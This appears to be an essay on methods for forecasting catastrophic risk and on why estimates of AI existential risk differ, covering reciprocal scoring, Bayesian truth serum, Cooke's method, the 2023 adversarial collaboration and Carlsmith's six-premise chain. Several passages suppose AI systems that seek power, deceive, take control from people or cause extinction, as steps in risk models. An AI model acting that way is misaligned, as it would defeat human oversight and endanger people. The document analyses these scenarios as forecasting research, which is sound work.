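### Testing it on questions with answers

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions that would resolve within four weeks. After exclusions, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for 30 June, on subjects such as Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups and offered five $100 prizes in each. In one group the prizes went to the people closest to the actual outcomes, and in another to those closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, the researchers chose the winners at random.

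The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, so more negative numbers are better. The first measure uses each person's middle estimate, and the second also uses the low and high values they gave.

| What the prizes rewarded | People | Middle estimate | All estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
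| Nothing (lottery) | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring on the first measure and slightly worse on the second, a difference that chance would produce about 3% of the time. Both groups beat the lottery group.

The 17 superforecasters on the panel scored −0.87 on the first measure, so people who tried to predict the panel's answers were predicting something close to the truth. The experiment shows that a panel's answers can replace the outcome when the panel is accurate. It can't show whether the method works when the panel may be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and none of the ten questions was about a rare event.

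Karger and colleagues then used the method to ask two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters how many Americans would die of Covid-19 if the government immediately adopted each of 11 policies or either of two packages of policies. Nobody could ever resolve these questions, because only one version of events would take place, so the teams predicted each other's answers. The researchers write that the resulting ranking of policies holds up in hindsight. That is encouraging, but the teams had plenty of fresh data on how the virus was spreading, and no comparable data exist for human extinction.

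A later paper by Karger and colleagues (2022) suggests wider uses for people's predictions of one another's judgements, such as deciding which explanations are insightful and which ways of reducing a risk would do the most good.

### Do the best judges of other people give lower estimates?

For dates after 2030, the tournament rewarded people for predicting what the superforecasters and experts would say. How well someone does this is called their intersubjective accuracy. People with high intersubjective accuracy gave much lower probabilities of human extinction by 2100, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports the same pattern for every source of risk.

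| Group | Best at predicting others | Worst at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% |
| Experts | 1.1% | 32% |

If people who understand other forecasters also understand the world better, this is a reason to believe the lower figures. But the pattern could also appear if the true risk were high. Karger and colleagues found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. Perhaps they assumed, as people often do, that others' views were closer to their own than was the case.

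Suppose the median of the others' forecasts is 1%, and each person's guess at that median lies halfway, on a logarithmic scale, between 1% and their own belief. Someone who believes the risk is 1% guesses 1% and gets a perfect score, while someone who believes it is 20% guesses 4.5% and scores worse. The scores would be the same if the true risk were 20%, because they are calculated without it.

The scoring formula can also favour low estimates. A third person, who believes 0.05%, would guess 0.22%. Her guess is as far off in relative terms as the 4.5% guess, but her penalty is only a twentieth as large under the squared distance that Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021.

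Superforecasters had higher intersubjective accuracy than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community, and many have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have known what their colleagues would say.

Carelessness might explain some of the very high figures. People who answer without much thought will predict other people's answers badly, and their own answers on a scale from 0 to 100% will often be far too high for a rare event. That would be a good reason to discount the 32%, but a weaker reason to prefer the best predictors' 1.1% to the median expert's 6%.

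Participants' accuracy on the tournament's first 38 resolved questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-range risk. This suggests that intersubjective accuracy does not reflect a general skill that leads people to low estimates, because if it did, the participants who were best at forecasting real events should have given low estimates too.

Money may have made little difference. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Extinction Tournament* argues that when the choice is between 0.4% and 3%, it is hardly worth working on an answer for a tiny gain in money or credibility, and that at some point you have to trust reasonable people with good track records to be honest.

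### Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for saying what they expect others to say. Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method Drazen Prelec published in 2004, instead rewards people for saying what they believe, even if nobody knows the right answer.

Each person answers a question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Their score has two parts. One part rewards accurate predictions of these shares. The other rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. It is the logarithm of a ratio, the share of people who gave the same answer divided by the geometric mean of the shares people predicted for it.

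Suppose survey respondents are asked whether the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is above 5%. They predict on average that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. Everyone who said yes gets a score of ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and everyone who said no gets ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13.

This encourages honesty because people's own opinions affect their guesses about others. A woman who thinks the risk is above 5% can treat her own opinion as evidence that others share it, so she will probably estimate that the view is more common than someone who disagrees would. She should therefore expect the group as a whole to underestimate how many people agree with her, so her honest answer is the one likely to score well.

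Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which the method made people more honest in online surveys. They also describe a simpler variant called choice-matching. Each person's score depends partly on how well the others who picked the same answer predicted everyone's answers, so people have an incentive to pick the answer chosen by those who think as they do.

The proof for Bayesian truth serum assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs and that their opinions differ only because they have seen different evidence. The concerned and skeptical groups in the 2023 study of AI risk don't meet this assumption, since sharing their evidence hardly brought their opinions closer.

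Even where the assumption holds, the method rewards honest answers but does not correct mistakes. If all the respondents relied on the same flawed paper, they can answer honestly, predict one another's answers perfectly and still be wrong.

### Self-resolving prediction markets

In an ordinary prediction market, traders buy and sell tickets that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. In a self-resolving market, payment doesn't depend on whether the event happens. People make forecasts one after another, and each can see all the earlier ones. After every forecast, a random draw decides whether the market closes. When the market closes, the organiser treats the last forecast as the best available answer and pays earlier forecasters according to how much they moved the market towards it. The last few forecasters receive a fixed fee instead.

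Suppose a trader lowers the market's forecast from 10% to 6%, and the last person says 5%. Under the logarithmic score, with 5% as the event's probability, the trader earns 0.05 × ln(0.06/0.10) + 0.95 × ln(0.94/0.90), or about 0.016. If the last person says 12%, the same formula gives a loss of 0.023.

The trader should report honestly if she expects the last forecaster to have learned everything the earlier forecasters knew and added some information of their own. This again requires forecasters to start from the same beliefs and interpret evidence in the same way. They also need to have different information, since otherwise the last forecast would just repeat the first.

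If all the traders share an error, the last forecast will contain it too, and scoring against that forecast will make the error look correct. A trader who spots the error gains by correcting it only if later traders are persuaded. If the market stands at 0.5% and she has good reasons to raise it to 5%, but expects later traders to move it straight back, she should expect to lose by reporting her honest estimate.

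### Cooke's method

Another approach is to test the experts first. The chapter *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* surveys ways of estimating existential risks and recommends wider use of several, including structured expert elicitation, in which analysts collect and combine judgements by a fixed procedure. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed one well-known version in the Netherlands for questions about the safety of engineered systems.

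Besides the questions of real interest, Cooke asks the experts about ten or so quantities whose values he knows and they do not. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert chooses them so that the truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time, between the low and middle values 45%, between the middle and high values 45%, and above the high value 5%. The example below uses two imaginary experts who each answered ten questions.

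| Where the true value fell | Expected | Dora | Erik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low value | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Between low and middle | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Between middle and high | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Above the high value | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |

Erik's ranges were much too narrow, since they missed the truth six times out of ten. Cooke's calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance as the expert being scored. It is about 0.68 for Dora and 0.002 for Erik. Cooke multiplies this score by a second one that rewards narrow ranges, so that nobody can do well just by giving enormous ranges, and uses the product as the expert's weight. Dora's answers would dominate the combined forecast unless Erik's ranges were several hundred times as informative as hers.

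Weights chosen to fit a set of questions will look good on those questions. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke checked for this with 33 studies that had used the method. They calculated the weights from 80% of the known-answer questions in each study and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. The weighted forecasts beat a simple average of the experts' forecasts in 26 of the 33 studies when judged on calibration and narrowness together. Chance would produce a result that good about one time in 1,000. But the advantage came from narrower ranges, and the simple average did better on calibration alone.

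The test questions in these studies covered the same subjects as the questions of interest. For extinction, an analyst could ask experts about the death tolls of past epidemics or the speed of recent AI progress, but would have to assume that experts who know these facts also judge unprecedented events well. Cross-validation can't test that assumption, because the held-out questions also have known answers. The method also can't help if the experts share a false belief about catastrophes that the test questions don't cover.

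### Betting on the end of the world

Markets do well at many forecasting tasks partly because people who are wrong lose money to people who are right. This incentive fails for a ticket that pays £1 if humanity goes extinct by 2100. A buyer who turns out to be right will be dead, so the ticket is worth nothing to her, whether she thinks the probability is 0.12% or 20%. A seller would accept any price above zero, because nobody could collect the payout. If the ticket trades at all, its price should be close to zero whatever traders believe about the risk.

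The price could also depend on details that have nothing to do with the risk. Markets usually make sellers deposit enough money to cover the payout. If the deposit earns no interest and the seller could earn 3% a year elsewhere, tying it up for 75 years makes sense only if she can sell the ticket for at least 89 pence. Read as a forecast, that asking price would imply an 89% chance of extinction.

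One way around the problem is to pay the worried person first. A skeptic lends her money now, and she repays it with extra interest if humanity still exists in 2100. If she puts the risk at 20%, she should be willing to repay up to 1/0.8, or 1.25, times what she would owe on an ordinary loan. If the skeptic puts it at 0.12%, he would need at least 1.0012 times the ordinary repayment. Both should accept any multiple between these two.

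But a factor of 1.25 over 75 years is only about 0.3% a year. A lender who saw even a 0.3% yearly chance of default by the borrower or her heirs would want all of that extra interest to cover it. The interest rate would then reflect the borrower's credit more than the chance of the world ending. Shorter loans carry less default risk but also provide less information about 2100.

Disasters that leave survivors are easier to bet on than extinction, because winners could in principle collect. Collecting would still require working courts and banks, and money that had value.

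### Contradictions between 2050 and 2100

Checks for internal consistency also work on one person's forecasts for different dates. For example, a forecaster might give an 8% chance that an engineered pandemic will kill more than 1% of humanity by 2050, but only a 5% chance that one will do so by 2100. The second probability can't be lower than the first, because any pandemic that has happened by 2050 has also happened by 2100.

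Suppose a forecaster gives a pandemic an 8% chance of happening by 2050 but only a 5% chance by 2100. A bettor could make a Dutch book against her by selling her a ticket for 8 pence that pays £1 if the pandemic happens by 2050, and buying one from her for 5 pence that pays £1 if it happens by 2100. She would lose £1.03 if the pandemic came between 2050 and 2100, and 3 pence otherwise. One participant in the 2022 tournament remembered seeing people make this kind of mistake, giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050.

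Other contradictions appear only after some arithmetic. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) reports the tournament's median forecasts for this kind of pandemic at three dates. The last two columns of the table convert these forecasts into the implied yearly risk for each period, given that no such pandemic has happened before that period.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Per year, 2030–2050 | Per year, 2050–2100 |
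|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% | 0.36% | 0.05% |

The experts' figures imply that the yearly risk falls to about a seventh of its earlier level after 2050, which brings it level with the superforecasters'. A person could reasonably believe that, perhaps because she expects vaccines and detection to catch up with the technology. But suppose an expert gives these three probabilities and also says that the danger will be at least as great after 2050 as in the two decades before. A yearly risk of 0.36% for another 50 years leaves an 84% chance of escaping a pandemic in that period, so her probability for 2100 should be at least 1 − 0.92 × 0.84, or about 23%. She must give up either the 10.25% or her view of what happens after 2050, or else lower her figure for the years before it. (These are medians, so they need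 not describe any one expert.)

Both rows of the table pass the simpler test, but passing shows only that a set of forecasts is internally consistent. Multiplying all the superforecasters' yearly risks by ten and recalculating the totals would produce another set that passes. So would picking a probability for 2050 at random and using a formula to calculate the one for 2100 from it.

Failing the test is more informative because it proves that at least one of the numbers has to change, though it doesn't show which one. The forecaster who said 8% and 5% could pass by raising the second figure to 9% or lowering the first to 4%.

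## Why estimates of catastrophic risk differ

Two internally consistent forecasts can still differ by a factor of more than 100, as those of the concerned and skeptical groups did in 2023. A popular explanation is that forecasters picture the danger differently. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes two camps of experts, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they cannot. On this explanation, forecasters disagree mainly about model structure, meaning which causes, steps and paths lead to a catastrophe and how they combine.

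Estimates may differ for at least three other reasons. People may define the catastrophe differently, start from different base rates, or agree on every step but assign different numbers, called parameters, to the steps.

A final estimate doesn't show which of these is at work. Imagine a forecaster who sees three steps to a catastrophe. AI surpasses people by 2100 (probability 0.8), it has goals that conflict with theirs (0.5), and they fail to stop it taking control (0.5). Her estimate is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. Another forecaster could arrive at 0.12% in any of these ways:

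| What the other forecaster does differently | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Puts smaller values on two of the steps | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.015 | 0.12% |
| Adds three safeguards that each fail 18% of the time | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.18³ | 0.12% |
| Counts only extinction, and expects it in 0.6% of AI takeovers | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.006 | 0.12% |

Different base rates can produce the same gap. Suppose two people agree that the evidence about AI multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 25. If one starts from odds of 1 to 100, she ends at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. If the other starts from 1 to 20,800, he ends at a probability of 0.12%.

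*The Economics of p(doom)* uses a model that requires four component probabilities, but the experts had mostly published totals, ranging from the AI researcher Yann LeCun's 0% to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's almost 100%. The components in its scenarios are therefore "rough numerical guesses" chosen to fit the totals.

Asking people how they would react to new information can help. If it became certain that the AI's goals would conflict with people's, the forecaster with the smaller values would raise her estimate tenfold, to 1.2%, while the one whose model includes safeguards would double his, to 0.23%. If one of the safeguards turned out to be useless, his estimate would rise to 0.65% and hers would stay the same, because her model has no safeguards.

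But whether a disagreement is about structure or parameters depends on how detailed the model is. The forecaster with the safeguards could fold them into the last step by giving it a probability of 0.003 instead of 0.5. His model would then have the same three steps as everyone else's, and the disagreement would look like it was about a parameter.

### What counts as a catastrophe

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that people who give a probability of "doom" from AI may mean human extinction, a permanent loss of human power or the collapse of civilisation. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2023 study thought extinction was perhaps one-fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

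A looser definition can raise an estimate by much more than that. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 AI experts. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took extra precautions. For AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, the average answer was 21.5%. The experts in the 2022 tournament had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%.

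The tournament's threshold for a catastrophe was about 800 million deaths. The Delphi study set its threshold at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society, such as the end of democracy around the world. A single severe hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues attribute their higher figures to this looser threshold.

The Delphi study also reports averages, while the tournament reports medians, and a few high answers can pull an average far above the median. The two were three years apart, with AI advancing in between, and different people took part.

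The Delphi experts may also have meant different things by the same answer. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts could have imagined different routes to the threshold, and that some may have focused on money because it is easy to quantify. When the experts assumed "pragmatic" precautions, their average for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, but the description of these precautions was brief, so each expert could picture different policies. Two experts who both answered 20% could have had entirely different catastrophes in mind, so the study provides little information about model structure.

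### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The 2023 study gave all participants the same definition. It was an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree, designed to find what evidence would settle the dispute. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give the full account in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

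The organisers picked the 11 skeptics from people who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, the organisers wanted 11 people likely to put the risk above 10%. They began by asking staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, for recommendations.

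Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's view. The skeptics also read essays arguing that AI could make this century the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk.

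| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

By the end of the study, the most worried skeptic's estimate was still lower than that of the least worried member of the concerned group. Six of the concerned participants had lowered their estimates and none had raised theirs, but three of the six gave the political and public response to AI that spring as their reason. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments had started to discuss regulation. Some of the small convergence might therefore have happened without the study.

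Adversarial collaborations in other fields also tend to end without a clear winner. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of researchers who had taken part in such a collaboration reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement, one of which was that the groups had not understood each other. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, gives some reason to suspect this. It found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least worried, though learning about these ideas may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn about them. But in the 2023 study, 80 hours of reading and argument barely changed the median skeptic's estimate,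 and by the end each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Some participants still felt misunderstood, however, and repeating an argument may take less understanding than being persuaded by it.

The lists contain some of the best evidence that structure matters. The skeptics argued that many things would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group argued that many things would all have to go right for it to survive. Suppose there are five such things, each with an independent 50% chance of going wrong. With these same parameters, the risk of catastrophe is about 3% (0.5⁵) if all five must go wrong and about 97% if any one is enough.

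Different expectations about AI in the next few years explained little of the gap between the groups. Even knowing the answer to one of the best questions they found about events before 2030 would be expected to close only about 5% of it.

Participants also discussed whether AI would cause transformative economic growth by 2070. Even within each group, they disagreed about whether such growth should raise or lower the estimated risk. Some thought it would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought that AI capable of producing it would be dangerous. These opposite reactions suggest that participants' models of the risk differ in structure, but they don't prove it, because two people could accept both effects and disagree about which is stronger.

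### Four centuries apart

The skeptics gave a median 90% chance that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Almost all of their disagreement must therefore be about what happens after that. When asked in which year AI would have displaced humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the skeptics gave 2450.

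The two groups' expectations for the next 1,000 years were much closer. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance, and the median skeptic 30%, that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population, or bring average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. People who nearly agree about the next 1,000 years can still disagree widely about this century. For example, a constant yearly risk that reaches 30% after 1,000 years adds up to only 2.7% over the first 77.

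Timing is a parameter, but the skeptics' reasons for a late date partly concern structure. Some thought AI would need strong physical as well as mental abilities to do severe harm, and that people would remain necessary for many unusual tasks. These add steps between powerful AI and a catastrophe. The question about displacement was also ambiguous. The reader who commented on extinction asked whether displacement would include a world in which people follow the advice of AI systems that serve their interests. Someone who counts that world would give an earlier date than someone who doesn't, even if they expect the same events.

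The similar totals for 1,000 years also combine very different outcomes. These are the medians for some of them by 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI unintentionally causes extinction | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| People's misuse of AI greatly lowers well-being | 2% | 4% |

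The skeptics gave a higher probability than the concerned group to AI misuse that makes people miserable, so they don't simply think everything about AI is less dangerous. The groups differed most about AI killing everyone on purpose, by a factor of 600. These figures show which paths the groups disagree about, but not whether the skeptics leave out a path that the concerned group includes or give it a tiny probability.

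Changing the definition only partly reduces the ratio between the two groups' estimates, and it widens the gap in percentage points. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%. The ratio is 32, compared with 167 for existential catastrophe, so some of the skeptics' doubt is about whether the survivors of a disaster would also die. The gap is 31 percentage points, compared with 20 for existential catastrophe.

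The last explanation Rosenberg and colleagues considered was a difference in worldview. The skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans appeared. Neither base rate is obviously the right one for AI.

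The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. A skeptic who distrusts such arguments may have no rival model of AI. She might accept that the concerned group's model implies a 20% risk but give that model hardly any weight.

Everyone in the study used the same definition, so the gap must come from the other three sources, which are model structure, base rates and parameters. There were signs of each. The organisers chose the participants because their estimates were far apart, and the two groups also differed in background, base rates and attitude to theory. With 22 participants, the study can't show how much of the gap each difference explains.

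### Reviewers who shared a set of premises

Another group of forecasters did use a common model. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith for Open Philanthropy, breaks the risk by 2070 into six premises. Reviewers assigned their own probabilities to the same premises, and their overall estimates ranged from less than one in a million to more than three in four.

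Moderate differences on each premise can produce a very wide range of final estimates. Someone who gives each of the six premises 90% gets 0.9⁶, or 53%, while someone who gives each 30% gets 0.07%, more than 700 times lower.

The reviewers shared a list of premises and still differed by orders of magnitude, so agreeing on premises is not enough to bring estimates together. Structure could still be the main cause of the differences, because the reviewers shared only an outline. One reviewer may think people would probably correct a dangerous system because he has several specific safeguards in mind, like the forecaster who combined three of them in his last step. Another may give the same probability because she thinks people are generally good at fixing problems. Separating the effects of structure and parameters would require each reviewer to break every premise down further.

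More recently, a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, looked for an outline that everyone could accept. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* describes a public website where people fill in a shared probability tree. Each branch divides the possibilities in two, such as worlds where most of the danger comes from a single AI and worlds where it comes from several. One of the two must hold, so nobody can call the division false.

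Commenters objected that the tree left out factors they considered important, such as how fast AI would improve, whether present safety techniques would keep working, and whether governments would agree to a ban. One branch was whether the AI has an internal model of the danger it is causing, which two commenters thought was irrelevant. People can put numbers on a tree like this even if it has little to do with how they arrived at their beliefs, which is another reason not to assume that Carlsmith's reviewers shared a model of the risk.

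### Arguments on a podcast

Spoken arguments may be closer to how people think. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI. Their revised version of September 2026 covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

Two language models separately broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, and a third combined their results. The models classified every premise as a fact about the present, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. They also added premises that a speaker seemed to rely on but didn't state. The researchers then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones, mostly from people who had never debated each other, and had the models find where the two arguments in each pair conflicted.

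LeCun and Yampolskiy were one such pair. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure by one of them, and whether past success in countering new technologies is a guide to dangers that allow no second chance. The models classified these respectively as a forecast, a causal claim and a fact. All three were "root" disagreements, meaning that settling one would not resolve either of the others.

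The table below groups the root disagreements about existential risk across 7,477 pairs by type. The last column gives each type's share of the premises, which is how often it would cause disagreement if every premise were equally disputed.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of premises |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
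| Value judgement | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions account for the remaining few percent. Koçak and colleagues describe the central dispute as design versus emergence, meaning whether AI is an artefact whose makers can anticipate what it does or a process that can develop abilities and goals nobody planned.

An earlier abstract of *Why They Disagree* said that disagreement about existential risk arises "fundamentally from differences in causal premises". The revised version gives both causal premises and forecasts as the main sources. This puts less weight on the structure of people's causal models, because two people who agree on how a catastrophe would happen can still disagree about how soon or how likely each step is. Even a causal disagreement may be about a parameter, as when two speakers both include a safeguard in their models but disagree about whether it usually works or usually fails.

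The percentages are also based on the number of disagreements, not on how much each one affects anyone's estimate. LeCun and Yampolskiy's three root disagreements count equally, even though the one about recovery might explain nearly all the difference between their probabilities and the one about history almost none.

The method may also undercount differences in definition. Before looking for contradictory premises, the models discarded 18% of the pairs because one person could hold both conclusions without contradiction. If an optimist says humanity will survive and a pessimist says it will lose control of its future, both can be right, and they may be talking about different things. In the same researchers' analysis of AI companions, where people often disagree about what a real relationship is, the models discarded 74% of the pairs.

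Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, which suggests the extraction was reliable, but deciding whether a contradiction concerns a cause or a forecast takes more judgement. Guests on one podcast are also not a representative sample of people who estimate catastrophic risks, and many gave no probability.

### Is there one right probability?

A more radical argument, from 2026, is that such disagreement may be impossible to resolve because the evidence does not favour any one probability. Here, a probability is canonical if every reasonable scientific approach would give nearly the same figure from the available evidence. The chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth this century is canonical because astronomers can measure orbits, and those measurements would soon bring together people who started with very different estimates. According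 to the argument, evidence about AI cannot bring estimates together in this way, because models that predict disaster and models that predict safety both fit everything that has happened so far.

Suppose there are two models of AI, one giving a 50% chance of catastrophe and the other 0.1%. Someone who thinks the first model is 40% likely to be right should put the risk at 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 0.1%, or about 20%. Someone who thinks it is 0.04% likely to be right should put the risk at about 0.12%. They agree on what each model implies and differ only in how likely they think each model is to be right. If both models predicted everything observed so far equally well, those observations don't change the odds between the models, so neither person should change their estimate.

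One standard way to favor simpler models is to find the shortest computer program that expresses each model and halve the model's weight for every extra bit. But the length depends on the programming language, just as an idea that takes one word in a specialist's vocabulary may take a paragraph in ordinary English. In the example, the two people's odds on the dangerous model differ by a factor of about 1,670, which corresponds to 10.7 bits, or less than two characters of text. A program of fixed length can translate any language into any other, which limits how far the choice of language can shift the weights, but that limit could easily be much more than 11 bits.

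New evidence may even widen disagreement. If an AI system finds thousands of security flaws in software, one person may conclude that it would make attacks more dangerous, while another may conclude that it would help people repair flaws before anyone exploits them.

One objection to the argument uses the example of a planet that no large meteor has ever hit. If its inhabitants saw an object the size of the Moon heading straight for them, they could use physics to predict the result, although nothing like it had happened before. Supporters of the argument reply that the inhabitants would already understand how meteors work from other observations, whereas people still disagree about how an AI catastrophe would work. Another objection is that a perfect reasoner could settle the question using the huge amount of evidence the world contains about algorithms, economics and politics. Supporters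 reply that the amount of evidence makes no difference if the rival models predict all of it equally well.

The argument mostly assumes that people with different views of AI make the same shorter-range predictions, which is an empirical question. Some evidence supports the assumption. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar forecasts on 45 shorter-range indicators. But the experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to all four of the AI results that surprised both groups, so people with different views of AI don't predict exactly the same things.

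Even a small difference between the models' predictions would add up over time. If each year's events were 1.1 times as likely under one model as under the other, closing a 1,670-fold gap in the odds would take about 78 years. If they were twice as likely, it would take about 11 years. The argument is therefore a better explanation of why estimates have not converged so far than a reason to think they cannot.

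Part of the argument is about definitions. If a catastrophe means the permanent loss of humanity's potential, no observation can confirm it, because humanity might always recover later. Any rule that settles the question after a limited time will misclassify some possible futures. This is a good reason to avoid the word "permanent" in a forecasting question. The problem doesn't apply to the tournament's definition of extinction, which is a population below 5,000. The 2023 study's million-year limit on recovery is absurdly long, but it is finite.

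If the argument is right, differences in structure could explain the whole gap between 20% and 0.12%. But the argument is about ideal reasoners and includes no data on why actual forecasters disagree.

### An experiment that swaps structure and parameters

None of these studies changed the structure of people's models while keeping the parameters fixed, or the other way round, though an experiment could do both.

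The organisers would first give everyone the same definition and deadline, and record each person's starting base rate. A few people from each camp would then draw their camp's diagram of how a catastrophe could happen. Each camp would put values on every step in both diagrams, including those it had not thought of.

Suppose the concerned camp's diagram has three steps, and the skeptics' has the same three followed by three safeguards that would all have to fail. The concerned camp gives the steps 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, and thinks each safeguard would fail 70% of the time. The skeptics give the steps 0.8, 0.3 and 0.25, and think each safeguard would fail 27% of the time. Multiplying gives four estimates:

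| | Concerned camp's values | Skeptics' values |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned camp's diagram | 20% | 6% |
| Skeptics' diagram | 6.9% | 0.12% |

Switching to the skeptics' diagram lowers the initial 20% estimate by a factor of 2.9, and then switching to their values lowers it by another factor of 58. In the opposite order, the values account for a factor of 3.3 and the diagram for 51. The second change looks far more important because the two camps' views on safeguards have no effect until the safeguards are in the diagram. A study that used only one order could therefore make either change look more important, depending on the order chosen. Averaged over both orders, the diagram accounts for a factor of about 12 and the values for about 14.

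Herrington's website can replace one person's value at any branch with another's and show how much the final estimate changes, but this only works if everyone uses much the same tree.

These calculations would show what the models imply, but forecasters may not believe their own models. The organisers should therefore randomly assign new forecasters from each camp to the four combinations in the table, have them work through their combination, and then ask for their own probability of catastrophe. If concerned forecasters work through the skeptics' diagram with their own camp's values, arrive at 6.9% and still say 20%, their estimate probably doesn't come from either diagram. It may come from a base rate or from distrust of long chains of reasoning.

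The experiment would need many more people than the 2023 study. If estimates within a camp typically vary by a factor of ten, it would need roughly 130 people in that camp to have an 80% chance of detecting a threefold effect of the diagram or the values. Testing whether the effect of one depends on the other would take about four times as many.

A longer chain may lower people's estimates even if it adds nothing new, so some concerned forecasters would also need to see their own camp's diagram with its last step split into several smaller ones and no safeguards added. If their estimates fall as much as those of people who see the skeptics' diagram, the length of the chain is enough to explain the drop.

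## Breaking an estimate into a chain of steps

To compare their models of a catastrophe step by step, people first have to break their estimates into steps, and how they do this can change the final number. A good example is the six-premise chain in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which has produced answers from less than one in a million to more than three in four. The argument is about AI systems that try to gain and keep power over people because power would help them achieve their goals. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true.

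| Premise, for the period to 2070 | Probability | Running product | Estimate if this premise and all earlier ones prove true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how power would help it | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% | 9.9% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 24.7% |
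| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 38% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

The product of the six probabilities is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but left the individual probabilities in the report unchanged.

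Modest changes at every step have a large combined effect. Adding ten percentage points to each probability (and making the last one 100%) gives 12.7%, while subtracting ten points from each gives 1.6%. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values, he got about 1% and 40%. He says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he is thinking about.

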